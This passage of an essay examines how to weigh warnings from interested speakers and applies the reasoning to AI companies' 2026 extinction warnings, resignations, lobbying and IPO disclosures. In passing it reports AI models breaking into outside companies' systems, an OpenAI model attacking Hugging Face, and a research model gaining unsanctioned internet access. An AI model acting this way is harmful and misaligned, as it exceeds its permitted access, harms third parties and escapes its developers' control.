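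This version assumes that politicians propose whatever they think best. In Cukierman and Tommasi's (1995) working version, politicians also think about the next election, and the effect applies mainly to drastic changes. Right-wing parties are more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, while left-wing parties are more likely to carry out extreme right-wing ones. This reversal is also more likely when drastic changes are rare and voters must approve them before seeing the results. Their examples include Menachem Begin, who returned the Sinai to Egypt after years of opposing such deals, and Carlos Menem, the Peronist president who brought market reforms to Argentina. They acknowledged that Margaret Thatcher, who privatised industries as her supporters expected, does not fit the pattern.

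Their politicians' talk is not cheap talk, because a proposal commits the party that makes it. Also, not every surprising policy reveals something about the facts. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) distinguishes issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. If Nixon had just come to care less about communism, a voter who still cared would have had no reason to follow him.

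### How people correct for a known bias

Real listeners do some of this. Birnbaum and Stegner asked 121 students to value imaginary used cars. For most cars, the students saw an estimate from someone who had inspected the car, often alongside the price in a standard trade guide. The inspector was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and knew a little, a fair amount or a lot about cars.

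Students adjusted the estimates in the right direction. When judging a fair price, they treated a $500 estimate as about $538 if it came from the buyer's friend, who had a reason to aim low, and as about $459 if it came from the seller's friend. They then averaged the adjusted estimate with the guide price, giving the estimate more weight if the inspector was an expert.

An inspector's bias affected the students' prices more when the inspector was an expert. For a car with a guide price of $450 and an inspector's estimate of $500, the weights that Birnbaum and Stegner fitted to the students' answers give a price of about $481 if an amateur inspector is the buyer's friend and $448 if he is the seller's, a gap of $33. With an expert inspector, the prices are about $510 and $454, a gap of $56. This is reasonable, because the less weight a listener gives an estimate, the less they need to correct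 for its bias. Students also gave biased experts less weight than independent ones, which makes sense if they were unsure how large the bias was.

A listener who knows roughly how far a speaker slants a number can subtract the slant and keep most of the information. She cannot do this with a warning that contains no number, so asking the contractor how wide the crack is would help. But the friends in the experiment were imaginary and could not react to the students' corrections. A seller's real friend, expecting buyers to subtract $40, might add $80, as the flood officer would.

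Birnbaum and Stegner also looked for signs that people give extra weight to an estimate that goes against the inspector's bias, but found only suggestive evidence. They pointed out that even without extra weight, a nuclear power company's scientist who calls reactors unsafe could change more minds than a neutral scientist who says the same, because listeners would correct for the company scientist's expected bias.

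A newer experiment suggests that people give too little weight to statements that go against a speaker's bias. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) had people guess whether a ball drawn from an urn was blue or red after consulting one of two experts. An expert who knew the colour reported it truthfully, and one who did not know reported his favourite colour. So if the expert who favoured blue said "red", the ball had to be red. Participants knew these rules, but they often changed their beliefs too much when an expert reported his favourite colour and too little when he reported the other one.

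The urn experiment leaves out what makes an unexpected speaker impressive in ordinary life, such as a lost job or an angry audience, and participants had to work out the implication from stated probabilities. They may do better when judging real speakers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that listeners generally overrate unexpected positions. Listeners may trust a speaker who makes a visible sacrifice too readily and also give too little weight to an unexpected statement that involves no sacrifice.

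### What a motive cannot show

Suppose the resident decides that the contractor was equally likely to give his warning whatever the state of the dam. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should return to her original 20%. His wish to sell barriers is no reason to go to zero, because a speaker's motive affects how much a claim counts as evidence, not whether it is true.

Learning who made a claim can change how convincing people find it. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 91 people how convincing they found various claims, then asked again after naming a source. A reliable source, such as a nurse speaking about cough remedies, raised the ratings by an average of 1.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An unreliable source, such as an oven salesman on commission speaking about ovens, lowered them by 0.7.

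Hearing someone assert a claim should make a listener believe it less only if that person is more likely to assert it when it is false than when it is true. This could happen if the contractor had secretly bought land below the dam. He might then keep quiet about a real crack until he had sold the land, and talk about cracks only when he knew there were none. A motive to exaggerate is not enough to justify lowering the belief, because someone who exaggerates also gives the warning when the danger is real.

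The participants may not have been making this mistake, however. They first saw each claim without a source and might have assumed that it came from someone who knew the subject. Learning that it came from a salesman would then remove a reason they had for believing it. Similarly, a resident who reads about the crack in a newspaper and later learns that the contractor was the only source should lower her belief, but only to where it was before she read the article.

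His motive also has no bearing on evidence that she can check without relying on him. If he tells her where the crack is and an independent inspector finds it there, it doesn't matter that he wanted to sell barriers. She should apply the same reasoning to people who deny the danger. If the dam's owner would call the dam sound with probability 0.95 when it is sound and 0.90 when it is not, the owner's assurance should lower her estimate from 20% to 19%.

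## Which way do AI developers' interests point?

People expect different things from AI companies, so a warning may surprise only some of them. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine a glossy report in which Ford says its F-150 trucks may soon start catching fire, and that it can't do anything about this while less careful car makers exist. He finds the idea absurd because car companies normally say their cars are safe. For a listener who expects the same of an AI company, a warning of catastrophe is an unexpected position, and augmentation should make it more believable. It didn't for Newport, who called the warnings "doom trolling". Like the Finnish respondents who distrusted people arguing against their own interests, he seems to have suspected another motive.

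Other listeners expect technology companies to boast about how powerful their products are. The same warning doesn't surprise them, because calling a product dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, as when an arms manufacturer advertises its missile as deadly.

Each comparison fits part of what AI companies say. A truck that catches fire is defective, and nobody would pay extra for it, while a missile is dangerous because it does what the customer wants. An AI model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous in the same way, so a company that warns about it is also advertising it. A model that its maker can't control is more like the truck.

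In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* quotes a post in which he also wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The estimate could be read as a boast about the technology, but the admission is harder to read that way, since he was saying that his employer doesn't know how to make its future products safe.

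### Warnings as advertising

Critics called these warnings advertising long before any AI company planned to sell shares to the public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of researchers and other executives. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that they signed voluntarily.

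The next day, Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning*, compared the statement to "a reverse marketing campaign", because companies sell most technology products by promising to change people's lives, whereas these could kill people. He also objected to the comparison with pandemics, which made the danger look like a natural event when the signatories' own companies were creating it. But he did not think the warning was false.

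Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI's dangers are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". AI is extremely expensive to build, its business model is still speculative, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings worth a trillion dollars. Investors need a reason to believe that the technology is worth so much, and a technology that could wipe out civilisation can presumably also do routine work such as answering email. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real.

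A warning can work as advertising even if nobody meant it to, and in that case its usefulness to the company is no evidence that the speaker was exaggerating. That usefulness might still affect which warnings the public hears. A company could tolerate alarming remarks from employees when they don't hurt its business and discourage them when they do. The public would then get a distorted picture of what employees think, even though every warning it heard was sincere.

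In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction helps executives avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She isn't much interested in what they believe. She finds it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI. But they also spoke within days of a researcher's widely read resignation from Anthropic, and after a summer in which AI models broke into outside companies' systems. Griffin had made the same complaint about distraction in 2023, so the timing in 2026 adds little to the argument.

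Critics often call such warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a professor at Virginia Tech, coined the word for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was writing about critics who believe the claims of a technology's promoters and base their fears on them. Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, understood it that way when he recommended Vinsel's essay. The word has since come to cover the promoters themselves. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies it to Hubinger and to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned.

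Seymour accepts that both men believe what they say. He thinks they mistake regular patterns in a model's output for goals that the model really has and could act on. He is therefore accusing them of knowledge bias, although the headline's phrase "sales pitch" suggests reporting bias. Only evidence about how the models behave could settle whether he is right.

Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules of their industry to suit themselves. A large company can easily pay for licences, audits and lawyers, but a start-up or a group that gives its models away may not be able to. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. That same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules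 that would suit their companies.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has made similar accusations against Anthropic. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said in July 2026 that efforts to restrict open models would cripple American developers who build on them. That dispute was about whether Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property to make their models, so it is evidence of a commercial rivalry but not that anyone invented a danger to gain an advantage.

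People who want strict regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, worries that the people building AI might decide how to govern it, which he considers a more immediate danger than extinction. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Neither needs to show that the warnings are false, because a company can be right about a danger and still propose rules that mainly help itself.

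### Warnings as honesty

The simplest reply to the hype reading is that these concerns go back decades, to before the companies existed. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave this reason when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" (testimony published on openparliament.ca). He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thought they were mainly desperate, because they were a few years from building something that frightened them and did not believe anyone could stop the race. He also said that many of them want to make a lot of money.

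Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, say much the same in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. They report telling Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI would be foolish and likely to increase the danger. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against making AI models ever larger.

This history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still have found a use for it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no product to promote. But he helped found it later that year, and Seymour points out that the fear was part of the case for founding it, as a rival to DeepMind. Altman could therefore have had a motive for the warning even without a product,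 because it could attract donors and researchers to a new laboratory.

The behaviour of other technology companies is better evidence. If talk of extinction helped sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should have joined in, but for years most of them played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos called them overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving. That year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia profits from almost every AI company's growth, so Huang should have been one of the first to notice if fear increased sales.

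Zuckerberg also seems to have thought that such talk was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

The hype reading is compatible with this, because an established company has more to lose from frightening people. Public fear of AI could bring regulation that affects Meta's advertising business and Microsoft's office software business. A young laboratory that needs billions of dollars might gain more from seeming powerful. But advocates of the hype reading would then have to say that fear benefits only certain companies at certain times, and explain why Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the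 future of AI did not mention extinction, though by then his company needed far more money than in 2015.

Some people outside the AI companies share the concern, which makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the two most cited scientists in the field. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio never ran one of these companies. While chairing the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%. She had spent her career opposing the power of large technology firms and had no reason to advertise for them, though her estimate sounds offhand.

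However, not all of the outsiders are independent sources. David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid, but he was reacting to reports about what the companies' models had done. When a journalist or senator agrees with Hubinger because they believe him, their agreement adds little evidence to what he said. Hinton's and Bengio's views are stronger evidence because they can assess the technology themselves.

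### What the companies did about regulation

Companies can sign a statement about extinction without giving anything up, but a law could cost them money. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had helped to write, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required companies training the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, and it would have let the state sue those whose models caused a disaster.

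OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta's position was predictable, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement the year before. Their opposition counts against the capture reading, at least in its simple form, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared most small companies. It also did little to support their own warnings. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, which a sincere person could believe. But a company that warns of danger when warnings commit it to nothing, then resists the first binding rules, gives listeners a reason to discount those warnings.

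Anthropic asked for the bill to be weakened. After the legislature made some of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This fits the honesty reading better, though the support was lukewarm and Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of the bill, some of them against their employer's position, so a company's public policy is a poor guide to what its staff believe.

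In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the draft the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

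Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both would require outside evaluators to assess the companies, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would be required to consider the harm to the company of blocking the model but not the harm to the public of allowing it. States would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

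The draft does not look much like an attempt to burden rivals, though its threshold could have that effect. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's current law, which would bring in more competitors. But if audits were cheap and easy, competitors would have no trouble passing them either. Anthropic seems to have wanted protection from governments more than from other companies, which is a selfish motive but different from the capture that Ng and Sacks describe.

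The draft is harder to reconcile with a sincere belief that AI might kill everyone. Someone who believed that should want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, especially one built by a less careful rival. The best defence is that Anthropic could fear both superintelligence and officials who want to punish it, because it had recently experienced how officials use such power. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a security risk. A district court called this retaliation in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the label a month later.

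Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft left out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing, since an opening proposal usually asks for more than its sponsor expects to get. But Hashim also praised the draft's rules on companies' security and its coverage of models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Employees who are worried about AI talk about these same dangers. Because the draft was confidential, Anthropic could not have included these provisions to impress the public, so they are modest evidence that the concern is real.

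### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Barbara Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. Madison Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

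American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic may not be arguing against its own interests by including these warnings. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over a disclosed risk that never happened, so lawyers include almost anything plausible. The same pages warn that Anthropic might fail to keep important staff. The length of the warnings shows that the company and its lawyers didn't think they could safely omit the danger. That is some evidence that they didn't simply invent it, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

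Still, a company advertising a powerful but well-managed product would prefer to leave out some of the admissions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it did not know what return its safety spending would bring, and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive. Mills adds that, according to the filing, the abilities of Anthropic's models could grow faster than its ability to make them safe.

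The founders' letter to investors is closer to what Serazio had in mind. No law requires a company to describe its character, and in the letter the founders say they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Here, mentioning the dangers helps to sell the company, because an investor who believes in them may prefer a developer that seems careful.

Nobody has shown whether danger raises or lowers an AI company's value. Editors at the news site TechCrunch disagreed about it in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Kirsten Korosec suggested that investors might pay more for a model that seems dangerous because they see danger as a sign of technical progress. Sean O'Kane replied that the latest incidents, such as an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, looked like the result of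 companies not fully understanding their own models, rather than polished publicity.

Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during the September alarm. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings about AI work as hype, but share prices move for many reasons. Researchers could compare how prices respond to warnings about powerful models with how they respond to warnings that companies are losing control. If warnings do work as hype, prices should rise after the first kind and perhaps not fall after the second.

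A stock market listing is also a recent motive. It could have influenced what executives said in 2026, but not what Altman wrote in 2015, and probably not the statement he and Amodei signed in 2023. For those years, a critic has to point to private fundraising or recruitment.

### Who joins an AI company, and what they see there

Even if every employee is sincere, listeners may suspect knowledge bias, because people do not join AI companies at random. Someone who thinks AI will never matter much has little reason to work at Anthropic, which recruits people who believe AI could transform or destroy the world. Seymour notes that Amodei was close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and that effective altruists had long discussed "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of disaster. If a company hires from such a group, many of its employees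 will be worried before they see any of its models.

Working there could strengthen the belief. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes an imaginary Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and spends evenings and weekends discussing its promise and dangers with equally obsessed friends. Hundreds of employees with the same reading, friends and assumptions may also make the same mistakes, like the hydrologists who all learned from the same textbook.

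Selection can also work the other way. People who think the danger is extreme may refuse to work for any company that adds to it, so those who join may be calmer than others who study the subject. Their salaries and shares also depend on the company surviving. Believing that the danger is real but that their own employer can manage it would be convenient for them, and people often come to believe what is convenient without noticing. This kind of knowledge bias would make insiders' warnings too mild.

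Insiders also know things that outsiders do not. The same Axios article points out that the laboratories work with models for weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios reporters say that they have talked to dozens of people inside the companies who sounded increasingly frightened, and that ignoring them seems reckless.

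The value of this access depends on the claim. An employee who says that next year's models will be much better at breaking into computers may have watched an unreleased one do it. But nobody has seen a superintelligence, including the employees who say that one would probably escape human control. Unreleased models can provide relevant evidence, such as whether today's systems already deceive their developers or resist correction, but predicting extinction from that evidence takes an argument that outsiders can examine as well as anyone. Anthony Ha, another of the TechCrunch editors, pointed out that Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a personal estimate that nobody could check by calculation.

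Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This may be because they know the most, which would make their concern strong evidence. But people who feared AI founded the company, so its senior employees are also likely to be those who joined earliest and were most worried to begin with. Telling these explanations apart would require recording what employees believe when they arrive and asking them again later. If recruits who joined for the salary also grew more afraid, self-selection could not explain that increase.

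### What each audience wants to hear

A listener who suspects reporting bias should ask who the company is talking to, because different audiences reward different messages.

| Audience | What it rewards | Likely effect on a company's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A powerful technology that the company can control | Overstates the technology's power and understates the risk of losing control |
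| Legislators | Reassurance if the company wants to avoid rules, alarm if it wants particular ones | Could go either way |
| Recruits who worry about AI | A company that takes the danger seriously | Overstates the danger, or the company's efforts to deal with it |
| Staff | Candour for those who are worried, optimism for those waiting to sell shares | Could go either way |

Altman's record shows why the audience matters. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns, but left out the threat to human existence that he had described in 2015. Two weeks later, he signed the extinction statement. His beliefs can hardly have changed so much in that time. He understated the danger to the people best able to regulate it, perhaps because he thought senators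 would find talk of extinction strange or would respond with stricter rules than he wanted.

Coxon described the same tendency among other insiders. In his resignation message, quoted in Rebecca Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Few outsiders can check this, and having just resigned over the danger, he may have remembered the frightened conversations best. But if he is right, reporting bias makes the public warnings weaker than the speakers' real beliefs, and listeners who discount them as exaggeration are correcting in the wrong direction.

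Companies also had a growing reason to calm the public. Axios reported that the laboratories were already worried about how much Americans disliked AI and data centres before Coxon's message appeared, and that they feared both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Those passengers would probably want the aircraft grounded, however impressive it was.

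Warnings are also less persuasive when the proposed remedy is too small for the danger. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that Amodei's proposals, which include transparency laws, research and progressive taxation, are modest for someone who thinks that AI may soon destabilise civilisation. Its explanation is that if one company stopped, employees would leave, investors would sue and China would continue. That makes the mismatch easier to understand, but it doesn't make the warnings more informative, because an executive who expects to keep building will act much the same whether or not he thinks the danger is real.

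### People who say there is little to fear

People who play down the danger deserve the same suspicion. Huang sells the chips, so he would have a reason to call AI harmless even if it were not, just as the owner of the dam would have a reason to call it sound. Zuckerberg told Musk fairly openly what he hoped to avoid. Their reassurances are expected positions, so a listener learns very little about AI from them.

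LeCun is a harder case. He worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and rules against doing so would have hurt it. But he is also one of the founders of modern AI research, and he has argued for years, on technical grounds, that systems like today's cannot become superintelligent. If access to unreleased models is a reason to believe Hubinger, it is also a reason to listen to LeCun, who saw Meta's and was not alarmed. Anthropic's models were generally more capable, which is some reason to give Hubinger's experience more weight, though not on questions of theory.

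In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fear was "becoming a panic". Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. A listener who reasons this way, like the cynics who reinterpret good deeds, can explain away any sacrifice. Sacks made a better point when he said that companies afraid of their own models should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A company that did so could not be trading its restraint for favourable rules. But the advice also suits Sacks, an adviser who would rather leave AI to the courts than create a system of approvals.

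Critics of the industry have interests too, though usually much smaller ones. Ioan Marc Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) dismisses the warnings as criti-hype. It appears on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks for donations and concentrates on AI's everyday harms. The campaign may get less attention if people worry about extinction instead. Jones supports his case with failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. But Gates was promising that technology would solve a problem, so his mistake is a reason to distrust optimistic executives at least as much as frightened ones. Yudkowsky and Soares have never sold an AI model, but they have a book to sell and long careers built on the danger, so listeners may reasonably suspect them of knowledge bias.

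Some people have also changed sides. Senator Ted Cruz, who wants the United States to beat China in AI, had earlier promoted the idea that technology companies were using fear of extinction for their own ends. In September 2026 he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. This position is unexpected from him, and voters who share his politics may take it seriously. But he was reacting to the same incidents and insiders as everyone else, and with elections two months away he could also see how public opinion was changing.

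## What have the warnings cost those who gave them?

Listeners can attribute a warning to almost any motive, but fewer motives are plausible when the speaker loses something by giving it. One test is whether someone who did not believe the warning would have done the same thing. The answer depends on what the speaker expected to lose and gain at the time, not on the outcome, since some of the sacrifices turned out smaller than expected and some of the rewards larger.

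### People who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He didn't give up very much by leaving. He was 75, he had sold his start-up to Google for $44 million a decade earlier, and he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Someone in his position might have retired then even with no worries about AI.

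But that person would have had little reason to spend his retirement saying that the work he was famous for might end in disaster. Hinton had no company to promote, and he was already one of the best-known scientists in his field. What he said is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than his resignation, which mainly gave listeners one less reason to suspect reporting bias. He told the BBC that he also wanted to say some good things about Google, and that people would find them more credible if he didn't work there.

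Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, took a much larger financial risk. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox that May, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his shares.

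A person who thought AI was safe would probably have signed and kept the money. Kokotajlo might have refused out of resentment, but that would have been a lot of money to give up for that reason. He later became well known for co-writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, but he could hardly have counted on that when he left.

His refusal shows at most that he thought a catastrophe was likely enough to justify the sacrifice. He told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, but someone who put it at 10% might also have given up $1.7 million to be free to speak.

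Jacob Coxon's case is more disputed. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His statement that the warning was not a marketing stunt is no evidence by itself, since a marketer would say the same. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his Anthropic shares. According to Coxon, employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest and become theirs to keep, and he left after four. He still has shares in OpenAI.

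The timing is the most informative part. Someone who only wanted fame could have posted the same message two months later, after collecting the shares. Believing that the next few months were dangerous would be a reason not to wait.

Coxon told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That leaves out his OpenAI shares, which could rise if frightening stories make AI companies look powerful, but this is an unlikely motive because he accused OpenAI by name. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the next day Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would not help the value of those shares.

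Coxon did gain a great deal of attention. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* describes how he went from obscure researcher to notable critic overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew. Judging by Leike's figures, Coxon could have hoped for about six million views, which is still a large audience, so he may have wanted attention.

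A grudge seems less likely. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also said that the people around him sometimes seemed too afraid of OpenAI and China. An angry former employee would probably have been less fair. But admitting that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety also weakens his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly. His warning about Anthropic was mostly a prediction of where the race would lead, and listeners who think he is sincere still have to decide whether that prediction is sound.

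### People who stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Hubinger's post admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a terrible blunder or calculated marketing. If it was a blunder, he risked angering his employer just before it sold shares to the public. That risk soon disappeared when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. Hubinger and Marks could not have been sure of Amodei's support when they posted, but they knew that Anthropic's leaders had been giving similar warnings for years.

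Someone in their position who did not believe the warning would have had no obvious reason to repeat it, but would have lost little by doing so. Their posts are therefore weaker evidence of belief than Coxon's resignation.

Employees who warn about AI but stay in their jobs may still be sincere. A researcher who thinks AI is dangerous, and that research can make it safer, has a good reason to keep doing the research. If resigning is evidence of belief, staying is evidence against it, but very weak evidence when most believers stay. Suppose 5% of the employees who believed the warning would resign over it, and none of the others would. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee believed it should lower that to about 49% on learning that the employee had stayed.

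Employees' shares are a better reason for caution about people who stay. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a researcher about to join the company planned to stay financially comfortable even if the shares lost their value, but accepted that they might still distort incentives. A reader asked why someone whose job might include evaluating the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should take shares at all. An employee who irrevocably gave away all their shares would be more credible, both when warning of danger and when denying it.

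### Models held back

A company that withholds a product gives up sales, but it also suggests that the product is remarkably powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Journalists described the model as too dangerous to release. That November, OpenAI published the full version, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

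OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost no revenue. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results, which was embarrassing for a laboratory that had promised to be open. A promoter who did not believe the warning could easily have accepted this criticism in return for the headlines. The warning was also about disinformation, so even if sincere, it is little evidence of whether anyone at OpenAI feared extinction.

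Anthropic had more to lose in 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. Other customers would presumably have paid for it. But the restriction was also excellent advertising, and a company short of computing power loses little by turning customers away.

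Anthropic also gained a political argument. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei later cited the experience with Mythos Preview as evidence that governments should require outside testing. The commercial sacrifice had also shrunk by November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

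The restriction is therefore only modest evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed. But people can judge whether Mythos Preview was dangerous in this way without knowing what those leaders believed. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can check whether the flaw is real.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

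These pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race. They show that it took containment seriously, but not that it believed AI might kill everyone. A company that considered extinction a fantasy would also have stopped to fix a containment failure, since one of OpenAI's models had already attacked another company, Hugging Face, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws.

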